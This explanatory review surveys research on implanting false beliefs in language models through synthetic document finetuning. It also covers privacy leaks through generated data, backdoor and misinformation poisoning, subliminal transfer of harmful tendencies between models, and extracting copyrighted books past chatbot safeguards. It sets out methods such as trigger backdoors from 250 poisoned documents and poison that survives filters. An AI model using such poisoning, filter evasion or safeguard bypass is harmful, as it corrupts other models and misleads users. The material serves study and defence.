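A simulated web search that returned a full account of the truth had a much larger effect, substantially reducing belief in the planted claims. However, a search that returned the false account persuaded the untrained model about as well, so this mainly shows that models defer to search results. Still, a planted falsehood may do less damage in a system that looks things up than in one that answers from memory.

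### Where planted claims fail

The gravity claim is the clearest failure. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When models were shown the true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely, they mostly chose the true one for egregious claims. So the earlier knowledge can remain available even where SDF changes the answers to ordinary questions. Measurements of the models' activations also distinguished most planted falsehoods, though not the most plausible ones, from real knowledge.

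The original model's probabilities predict fairly well which false facts training will implant. Before training the model on any false claims, Slocum and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well different claims were implanted. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from one to ten was a much weaker predictor.

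Absurd claims also need more text. Models typically came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, they mostly answered direct questions as if the more plausible claims were true, while belief in the absurd ones was still rising. Repeating a smaller set of documents partly makes up for having fewer. When 2,000 documents were repeated to match the original amount of training, belief in the plausible claims was about as high as before, but belief in one absurd claim, about a supposed convention in computer code, fell from 80% to 50%.

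These amounts are far larger than the fifty or so documents that would probably teach a model the contents of Orrin's memo. Part of the reason must be that the model has already learned facts that contradict the false ones, but the tests are also more demanding than factual questions about a text.

Slocum and colleagues tested open models with between one billion and 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were as easy to fool as the smaller ones, or easier, even though they know more. The effects were strongest in GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the result may not carry over to the much stronger models of late 2026, but nothing in the trend suggests that the problem goes away with size.

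### Prompts and direct edits

The simplest way to make a model state a false claim is to put the claim in its prompt, which takes less compute than training. Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twenty system prompts for each claim, each meant to be as persuasive as possible, and kept the best one. On indirect tasks such as the Fermi estimates, the prompted models used the claim about as readily as the trained ones. But when told that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted models often went back to the true answer, while the trained models' answers barely changed.

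The other alternative is to edit the weights directly. AlphaEdit, the method they tested, looks for a layer of the model that holds an existing fact and treats one matrix of weights there as a lookup table. Let $W$ be that matrix, $k$ the activations that stand for the subject ("the best temperature for baking a cake") and $v$ the output that stands for the new answer ("450 °F"). The method searches for a change $\Delta$ such that

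$$(W+\Delta)k = v \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta K_0 \approx 0,$$

where $K_0$ collects activations from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The first condition installs the new answer. The second keeps the layer's response to other text nearly unchanged.

AlphaEdit performed badly in almost all of Slocum and colleagues' tests. It often installed one consequence of a claim without the rest. One reason is that each edit needs a short subject and a short answer, and a story is hard to split into such pairs. For example, "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding that context blurs the activations the edit depends on. Making many more edits per claim did not help consistently.

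The length of the story is only part of the problem, because editing also falls short on simpler facts. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B plausible updates, such as a company's new chief executive. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new fact 96.5% of the time when asked the original question and 63.2% of the time when the question was reworded. It was right 4.3% of the time when it had to use the new fact to work out another answer, as in "What is the slogan of the company this person runs?"

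Ordinary finetuning on questions and answers reached 86.5% on these multi-step questions, and Gao and colleagues' method reached 93.8%. Their method gives one copy of the model a background story, has that copy answer multi-step questions, and trains a second copy to give the same answers without the story. On questions that needed two or three new facts, the three methods scored 15.6%, 36.5% and 71.9%. Practice in using a fact seems to matter a good deal, especially when a model has to combine it with others.

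### Why the documents have to vary

Slocum and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents, keeping the total at 40,000 documents. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at using the claim in indirect tasks. This may help explain why Tian and Rizoiu's blunt false statements about capital cities had so little effect on their card game.

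Replacing the invented experts and institutions in the documents with famous real ones made no difference, and neither did removing them. Realism mattered much less than stating the claim clearly and staying consistent with the original description. One round of revision helped, but a second did not. Even a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, planted claims well when trained for ten passes over the documents instead of one.

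### How far the effects spread

A planted claim can change a model's conclusions well beyond the claim's own subject. Planting the inverse cube law, for instance, affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Slocum and colleagues wrote their documents in English, but the models gave the planted answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

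*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) found that the effects of training spread much less. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The models' attitudes shifted on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour in practical tasks did not change. Training on politically liberal or conservative conversations did change behaviour in a practical task.

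Differences between the tasks explain some of the apparent contradiction between the two results. Slocum and colleagues chose tasks whose answer depends on whether the planted fact is true, so accepting the fact should change the model's answer. An unfavourable view of factory farming doesn't dictate an answer in the same way. A false specification for the K4's seal would probably affect a model's recommendations more reliably than many articles saying that Orrin is a bad company.

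SDF can also damage a model in ways that have little to do with the false fact being taught. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested whether models could tell real things from fictional ones, including famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts and some made up for the test, such as a river called the Ondari. Models that had gone through SDF on a single false fact did worse than the original model. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning were no different from the original's, within the margin of error, so a developer who relied on those tests would not notice the damage.

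### When the documents admit that the claim is false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether several warning labels would keep a model from learning the false facts. One notice, placed at the top of every document, stated that the text was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. A longer version specified exactly which parts were untrue, and another described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan".

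The labels weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models identified the notice and answered no, but they did not apply that judgement during training. A likely reason is that next-word training rewards a model for predicting the text, and hundreds of tokens after the notice treat the claim as true.

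The researchers found one intervention that worked, which was to train models on conversations whose system prompt gave the false description, stated that it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When the prompt was removed after training, the models no longer held the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents, instead of in conversations, was only partly effective.

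So a label is poor protection for anyone who trains on rumours or forgeries. Suppose Orrin discovers that a rival wrote the K4 memo, and has a model generate thousands of documents from it, each headed "forgery". The memo's claim about a valve seal is plausible, so a model trained on those documents might still steer buyers away. Correcting the text itself looks safer, because in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment the model trained on corrected posts seldom repeated the arson story.

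### One model for any false fact

SDF needs a new training run for every claim, which limits how many claims a researcher can test. In November 2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* described an attempt to avoid this with a single model that accepts any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt.

The researchers had Claude models invent about 10,000 false facts in 31 fields and write documents that assume each one is true. They trained Qwen3-8B on these documents, each preceded by a tag containing its fact, and then tested the model with new facts in the tag. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added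 about ten percentage points. Adding documents per fact helped less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, going from 100 documents per fact to 500 raised the rate only from 28% to 32%.

On rough estimates and questions about consequences, the model performed almost as well as models trained on the individual fact, except for events after its knowledge cutoff. The gap was wider on practical tasks, where it often cited the prompt. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact and never named the tag. This raised the scores, but they acknowledge that it may only have taught the model not to mention its source.

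The method hasn't yet proved useful for its original purpose. In early trials on scenarios that test for misbehaviour, the tag did not clearly do better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt. The method also complicates auditing. The researchers chose a learning rate that left the model's belief unchanged when the tag was absent, so questions asked without the tag could miss the effects of the training.

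### The argument over deceiving models

Some AI safety researchers think developers should not plant falsehoods in models at all. Developers choose finetuning data to shape the model, so it is one of the few channels a model might have grounds to trust. Web pages and user messages also contain lies, but those are hard to avoid and don't come from the developer. Critics worry that a capable model that learns that developers plant falsehoods will doubt everything it received through finetuning, including important instructions. Developers may also someday want a model to rely on a promise, for example one made in return for admitting that it has been misbehaving.

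Defenders of the research reply that developers can disclose the practice without revealing which claims are false. They compare it to a virology lecturer who announces on the first day that the course contains some deliberate errors, meant to hinder anyone planning a weapon. Most students, they argue, would still trust the lecturer about everything else. Defenders also urge caution about using the practice in widely used products, as opposed to experiments.

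The critics answer that a model learns from the disclosure itself that its most privileged source is unreliable. They also doubt that experiments and products will stay separate. Researchers try to make their experiments resemble real use, so a model in real use may suspect that it is in an experiment.

Slocum and colleagues' results are relevant to part of this dispute. They trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's article about SDF before training them on false claims, and these models adopted the claims as readily as the others. As the earlier test showed, telling a model that it had been finetuned on something false made only a slight difference. Researchers could therefore disclose the practice, at least to models like these, and still implant false claims almost as effectively. But disclosure would not help the model much, since it still couldn't pick out the false claims.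 The experiments did not test whether disclosure would make a model trust its developer less.

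## Secrets and planted content that pass through generated text

Anyone who reads a collection made for synthetic document finetuning can find the planted claim, because every document treats it as true. Generated text can also carry content that a reader would miss. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, has the model write records of imaginary patients, and gives researchers only those. A second model trained on the imaginary records could still pick up private details about the real patients. Similarly, if the model that wrote the text had learned from poisoned data, or had a harmful tendency that its developer never noticed, the second model could pick up the planted content or the tendency.

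### What generated text gives away about private records

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, measured this kind of leak with canaries, which are invented texts that researchers insert into data to see whether they reappear. They prepared 1,000 canaries of 30 or 50 words each and selected each one with a 50% probability. They added 12 copies of each selected canary to the training data, which otherwise consisted of either 43,296 excerpts from film reviews or 120,000 news articles. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on this data and used it to generate a new collection of the same size.

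An outsider who has only the new collection then tries to work out which canaries were in the training data. This is a form of membership inference, which researchers usually carry out with access to the model itself. The most successful method was simple. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs in the generated text and uses the counts to calculate a probability $\alpha$ for the canary's wording. Some canaries consist of common word pairs anyway, so the method divides by the average for text from four reference models, two of which had trained on that canary:

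$$\text{score}=\frac{\alpha}{\tfrac14(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4)}.$$

Meeus and colleagues report the results as an AUC, the chance that a canary from the training data scores higher than one left out by coin toss. Guessing gives 0.5. For canaries that resembled the rest of the data, an outsider with only the generated text reached 0.74 with film reviews and 0.68 with news. An outsider who could also read the model's probabilities reached 0.91 and 0.99. In a further test, canaries had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be detected as readily from the generated text as from the model.

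The leak is real but limited. Few outsiders could train reference models on nearly the same private data, so most would get weaker results than these. An outsider would also need the canary's text to run the test. A rival with a leaked copy of Orrin's memo might confirm that it was genuine, but a distributor who had never heard of the memo would learn nothing from this method.

The generated texts rarely repeated the canaries word for word. On average, 4.9 of a 50-word canary's four-word runs appeared somewhere in the generated text when the canary had been in the training data, compared with 4.1 when it had not. For eight-word runs, the average was 0.1 in both cases. The evidence was in slight shifts in which words occurred together, so a search for copied sentences would have found almost nothing.

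Auditors usually make canaries as strange as possible, for example by stringing random words together, because models memorise strange text more distinctly. This is a poor choice for auditing generated text, because a model that has memorised a string of random words still writes an ordinary film review when prompted for one, and the random words never appear in it. As the canaries became stranger, outsiders with access to the model got better at detecting them, while those with only the generated text ended up close to guessing.

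Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries that begin like ordinary text and end strangely. On film reviews, canaries with 30 ordinary words followed by 20 strange ones gave an AUC of 0.76, against 0.67 for canaries without the ordinary opening. The improvement on news was smaller and less consistent. A hospital that tested only with random strings could wrongly conclude that its generated records were safe.

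### Rewriting patient records

Methods for teaching a model new documents mostly rewrite each document, which keeps much more of its content than writing freely in the same style. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested how this affects secrets. They used software to create 5,000 records of invented patients and added 100 canary records. Each canary ended with a made-up drug name, such as "Mabsartinib", and appeared between 1 and 64 times.

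They treated the records in various ways and then trained two open-weight models on them. To test for leaks, they gave each model the text of each canary record up to the drug's name, then ranked the true name by probability against 6,300 other invented names. The table gives the percentage of canaries whose true name ranked first.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 73 |
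| Names, addresses and other identifiers removed | 87 | 68 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 12 | 4 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5, with distinctive details replaced | 5 | 1 |
| Rewritten by Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 7 |
| Rewritten by Qwen3.5-4B, with distinctive details replaced | 24 | 6 |
| Original records, trained with differential privacy | 0 | 0 |

Removing identifiers barely helped because a drug name is not an identifier. Similarly, deleting "Orrin Pumps" from the memo would not remove the K4's end date.

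The figures for plain rewriting probably understate leakage. The prompt told the rewriting model to preserve every medical fact, and the published examples include both the patient's name and the invented drug, so the secret was still in the training data. But the test began with the original record, whose wording the trained model had never processed, and that alone would lower the score. Zhao and colleagues also asked direct questions, such as which medication beginning with M a patient had received. Among the models that leaked most, the two tests hardly agreed, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.05 for the two model families, so checking for a leaked secret requires asking in more than one way.

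Telling GPT-5.5 to replace distinctive details worked much better. It gave the patient a new name and address and substituted a real drug for the invented one. A model trained on these versions was typically no more likely to produce the secret than a model that had never trained on the records. There were exceptions. Among the canaries that appeared 16 times, Qwen3.5-4B had a 0.5% chance of producing one drug name and about a one in a hundred billion chance of producing the next most likely one. An average over all patients would not show that this one patient's secret had leaked.

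A secret is more likely to remain in the output when a model rewrites one document many times, because any version might include it. If the model leaves the secret in 1% of versions, independently each time, the chance that at least one of fifty versions contains it is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%.

### Differential privacy

Instructions to a rewriting model guarantee nothing. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result, and Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, explain how to apply it to generated data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into a trained model or a collection of generated text. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$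 of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, usually less than one divided by the number of records.

Let $S$ be the set of all collections of generated text that mention the K4's withdrawal on 30 June, and suppose that a model trained without the memo would produce such a collection one time in a million. Ignoring $\delta$, adding the memo can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million if $\varepsilon=1$, or about 3,000 in a million (0.3%) if $\varepsilon=8$. These limits hold however clever the outsider is and whatever else they know. Ponomareva and colleagues describe values of $\varepsilon$ below one as strong protection and values below ten as reasonable.

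The usual way to achieve this with a language model is to change the training procedure. Ordinary training averages the adjustments that a batch of records would make to the weights. The private version, DP-SGD, computes the adjustment $g_i$ for each record separately, shortens any that exceeds a fixed length $C$, and adds random noise to the total before dividing by the batch size $B$:

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_i g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\text{noise}\right).$$

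The cap stops a single unusual record from changing the weights much, and the noise hides its remaining influence. The guarantee also covers any text the model then generates and any other model trained on that text, as long as nobody uses the private records again.

Zhao and colleagues used DP-SGD with $\varepsilon=8$ to train their models directly on the original records. Neither model became noticeably more likely to produce the invented drug names, even those that appeared 64 times. This protection was much stronger than the formal guarantee, which applied to single records. For 64 copies of one record, $\varepsilon$ grows to as much as 512, which is too large to give a meaningful limit.

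An operator who wants a meaningful guarantee must therefore decide what counts as one record. Ponomareva and colleagues generally recommend grouping everything that one person contributed. By the same reasoning, fifty synthetic training documents generated from one memo would need to count as one record, or the guarantee for the memo would be fifty times weaker in $\varepsilon$.

Training with DP-SGD protects privacy but lowers a model's quality. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, models trained this way ranked below most of the others at predicting unseen medical records. DP-SGD also takes more computing because it handles each record separately and needs large batches. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that finetuning a language model with it typically requires a dataset covering at least tens of thousands of people or other protected units. They also cite interviews in which researchers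 and data scientists worried that the added noise would lead to wrong conclusions.

Differential privacy makes it nearly impossible to teach a model the contents of a few documents. It limits the influence of every document, so if only one document states a fact, it must also limit how well the model learns that fact. The method suits a hospital that wants a model to learn what its patients have in common, but it would be useless to Orrin if the company wanted its own model to answer questions about the memo.

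### How many planted documents are enough

Unlike the hospital, an outsider who plants content needs it to affect the weights. Researchers had generally assumed that the outsider must control a fixed percentage of the training data to do this. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. The documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it.

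The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In finetuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

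Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later finetuning that turns a model into an assistant.

The figure of 250 documents does not apply to false facts. Ordinary text contains nothing about how to continue after an invented trigger, so little competes with the planted behaviour, whereas a false claim about a vaccine competes with every accurate page on the subject. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents for each false claim, even though they chose all the finetuning data.

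The closest evidence on false facts in pretraining comes from medicine. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. Although the share of poisoned text was about six times that in Souly and colleagues' largest models, the effect was much weaker than a backdoor that works nearly every time. But even a small increase in harmful medical advice matters when many people use a model.

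A single percentage is not enough to tell whether a larger model would need more misinformation. If the effect depends on misinformation's share of the training data, a model trained on ten trillion tokens would need 100 million tokens of it. If the effect depends on the number of documents, as it did for the gibberish backdoor, the amount needed would stay the same however much clean text the developer added.

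Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, which doesn't require finding the bad text. It caught about 92% of the harmful answers, but roughly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. The approach needs a reliable database, which most subjects outside medicine lack.

### Whether poison spreads from one model to the next

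Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that ordinary poisoning seldom spreads through training data that a poisoned model writes for another model. Less than 0.1% of the text that their poisoned models generated contained the planted content, even when the attack worked well on the models themselves.

This is because the prompts rarely touch on the poisoned subject. A model trained to praise Donald Trump does so when a prompt mentions him, and few prompts do. Liang and colleagues examined large public collections of prompts and found that at most 0.24% of the prompts in any collection were relevant to the planted content they studied. Adding more poison to the first model did not help, because the attacker cannot control what the second developer asks it to write.

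This protection comes from prompting about many different subjects, whereas knowledge integration concentrates on one. An operator who wants to teach a model about valves prompts the writing model about valves thousands of times, and any of the responses could repeat something false that the writing model has learned about them. A false claim in the source document is even more likely to get through, because the writing model is prompted to restate the source. Most of the planted claims in Graf and colleagues' test survived rewriting.

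Liang and colleagues also showed that poison designed to spread is an exception to their main finding. It appeared in generated text much more often and affected the second model about as strongly as the first.

### Preferences passed on through lists of numbers

In all these cases the second model trains on text that states the planted content somewhere. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that when a "teacher" model with some trait generates data that has nothing to do with the trait, a "student" model trained on that data can still acquire it. They call this effect subliminal learning.

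In the best-known experiment, the teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 nano prompted to prefer owls. It continued lists of numbers, and a filter discarded any output that was not a plain list. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on the remaining lists, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Lists from a teacher without the prompt had no such effect.

Harmful tendencies can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then had it write lists of numbers and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to innocuous questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of ordinary teachers. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote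 solutions to school mathematics problems and a filter kept only those that were correct and looked harmless. About 8% of that student's answers were harmful, against less than 1% in the controls.

When Cloud and colleagues put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, its choice of animal did not change, so the lists do not seem to contain a code that a model can read. Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, as a simplified version of their proof shows.

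Suppose that a small change $\Delta$ to the shared starting weights gives the teacher its trait. The change alters the teacher's output on any text, including lists of numbers, by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each weight. Now train the student to match the teacher's output, using the squared difference as the loss. Its first step is in the direction $J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$. To see whether that agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two:

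$$\Delta^{\mathsf T}\left(J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta\right)=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The result cannot be negative, so the student's weights never move against the teacher's change and almost always move partly in the same direction, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and the argument no longer holds. The proof covers only one small step, so it shows that a trait can pass to the student but not how strongly.

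Cloud and colleagues' experiments fitted this account. Traits did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, or between most pairs of GPT models. They did pass reliably between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights.

Later papers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reported that the effect is strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, disappears when training updates all the weights, and depends heavily on how closely the test prompts resemble the training prompts. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) then reported producing the effect without LoRA in a 160-million-parameter model. It also found the effect between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures.

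Transfer between different models was far weaker, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo counted the training runs in which the student preferred the target animal more than every control student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student came from the same model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in the animal's probability. It happened in 14% of runs between two model families with different designs, and the median increase among those was 2.5 points. Shared starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary for transfer, but they account for most of the risk.

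Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. This preserved 40 to 92% of the effect in their smaller models but only 5 to 36% in larger ones with about a billion parameters, so frequencies are not the whole explanation.

In these experiments, one model passes a preference or a general tendency to another. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that it is unclear how more complex ones might be learned. The experiments provide no evidence that a specific fact such as the K4's withdrawal date could pass between models through lists of numbers.

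### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which poisoned data affected a model only after clean data was added, though developers tend to think of clean data as diluting bad data. The researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then trained a new student on the same lists mixed with 100,000 others, which the teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. This student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

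Training on the 5,000 lists for just as long still produced no German, so the extra training was not the cause. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when about 30% of them were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain that this depends on whether training links the German to the name Michael or to the number task. The name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, and training tends to link the German to the task, so it does not show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any German influence, so only the name distinguishes the poisoned lists. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the poisoned lists, and unrelated clean data did not produce it.

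The same thing happened with data unrelated to subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, each with a prompt that asked for the cheating. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were harmful, about the same as before training. The rate was 15.7% when the examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were honest answers under an ordinary prompt. The harmful rate under the ordinary prompt did not rise.

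These were small models, and the researchers had matched the clean data closely to the poisoned data. Similar matches can occur in practice, because developers often combine data of the same kind from several sources. The result also complicates Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. That finding may hold only when the clean text is general, and the amount may matter a great deal when the clean text resembles the poisoned data.

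### What screening can and cannot catch

Screening works best on content the text states outright. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each original medical record with its rewritten version and score how well the rewrite protected the patient's privacy. The scores closely tracked how much the trained models later leaked, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A hospital can run this check on its own records before training anything. A developer who downloads someone else's generated data usually can't, because the check requires the originals.

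A developer can at least estimate how much of a collection is machine-generated. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) does this using the range of the vocabulary, the number of rare phrases, and how closely several small language models agree on how predictable the text is. In small tests, the method ranked collections by their share of generated text, even when that text came from a model family it had not been tuned on. It assumes that nobody is trying to evade detection, and it does not check for poisoned text. Most generated text is harmless, so a high score is only a reason to inspect the collection more closely.

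Plausible falsehoods are harder to find because the reader has to know the subject. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health care, describes it as impractical for experts to read whole training sets.

When a trait passes through unrelated data, the text may contain nothing for a reader to find. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), an earlier article on the same research, Cloud and colleagues prompted language models to pick out the affected data, put examples into a model's context, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisoning survives both paraphrasing and filters, and that its strength depended on the share of poisoned data, not the number of examples. Training data can also pass a filter for harmful text and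 still make a model misaligned, as the school mathematics solutions in Cloud and colleagues' experiment did.

Training a small test model on each new batch of data measures the batch's effect directly, but it would have missed the backdoor that Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 lists produced in the full mixture. A developer has to test a model trained on all the data together, and even then the backdoor appears only if a test prompt happens to include the trigger. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where data and models come from. These records can show a developer when the model that wrote a batch shares its starting weights with the model about to train on it. Such batches deserve the most suspicion, however harmless they look.

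## Getting protected text back out, and whether the weights are a copy

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book can rarely inspect the training data. Her most direct way to get evidence is to extract the book's text from the model. If she succeeds, a further legal question is whether the model itself is a copy of the book. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed on this.

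### How researchers measure extraction

The standard test takes 100 tokens from a book, gives a model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A match much shorter than 50 tokens (about 37 words) could be a coincidence or a common phrase.

A single attempt can mislead, because models usually choose each token partly at random and so respond differently to the same prompt. Probabilistic extraction instead measures the probability $p$ that the model outputs the whole target passage. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

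$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose each attempt has probability $p=0.01$ of producing the passage. Ten attempts then have about a 10% chance of producing it, and a hundred have about a 63% chance. A 90% chance requires $n \ge \ln 0.1/\ln 0.99 \approx 229.1$, or 230 attempts. Someone without the book still couldn't tell which of the 230 outputs was correct.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate $p$ without making any attempts, by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.1%, which requires its 50 tokens to have an average probability of about 87%.

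To check that this threshold was strict enough, they ran the same test on books the models could not have memorised. They tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models were trained, and Phi 4 on older books, because its developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The only passages above the threshold were copyright notices and widely quoted text, such as verses from the King James Bible. In one of the new novels, no other passage reached a probability of even one in a quadrillion.

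### Open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 open-weight models. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the rest, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. They began a new test every ten characters and calculated each book's coverage, the share of its text that lies in at least one extracted passage. The table shows coverage at three thresholds for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was one of the authors suing Meta.

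| Model | Book | $p \ge 1\%$ | $p \ge 10\%$ | $p \ge 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

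All three models had trained on Books3, so a book can be in the training data without being memorised. Most of the 200 books look like *Sandman Slim*. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model tested, coverage of most books was below 2% at the 0.1% threshold. But it had memorised *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and defendants in copyright cases often use such figures to describe memorisation as a rare bug. The figure is correct, but an average hides the books that the model can recite from beginning to end, so it is no help to their owners.

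Coverage also varies between developers. For *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly drawn books, coverage was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B but about 4% and 6% in similarly large models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions usually memorised more than older ones. Some of this variation must come from developers' training choices, such as whether to remove duplicate text.

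A low score on the standard test is weaker evidence than a high one, because short prompts can fail to extract text that is in the weights. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% when the model received 50 tokens of the book before each target passage, and nearly 80% when it received 800.

Extracting short passages doesn't show that a whole book can be extracted, because the test supplies part of the original each time. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, with a small program supplying the chapter headings. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They say this extreme case doesn't represent most books.

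### Commercial models with safeguards

Companies that run commercial chatbots usually hide the model's probabilities, train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filter its output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could still extract long passages from four such models. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, and they counted only long blocks of nearly verbatim text.

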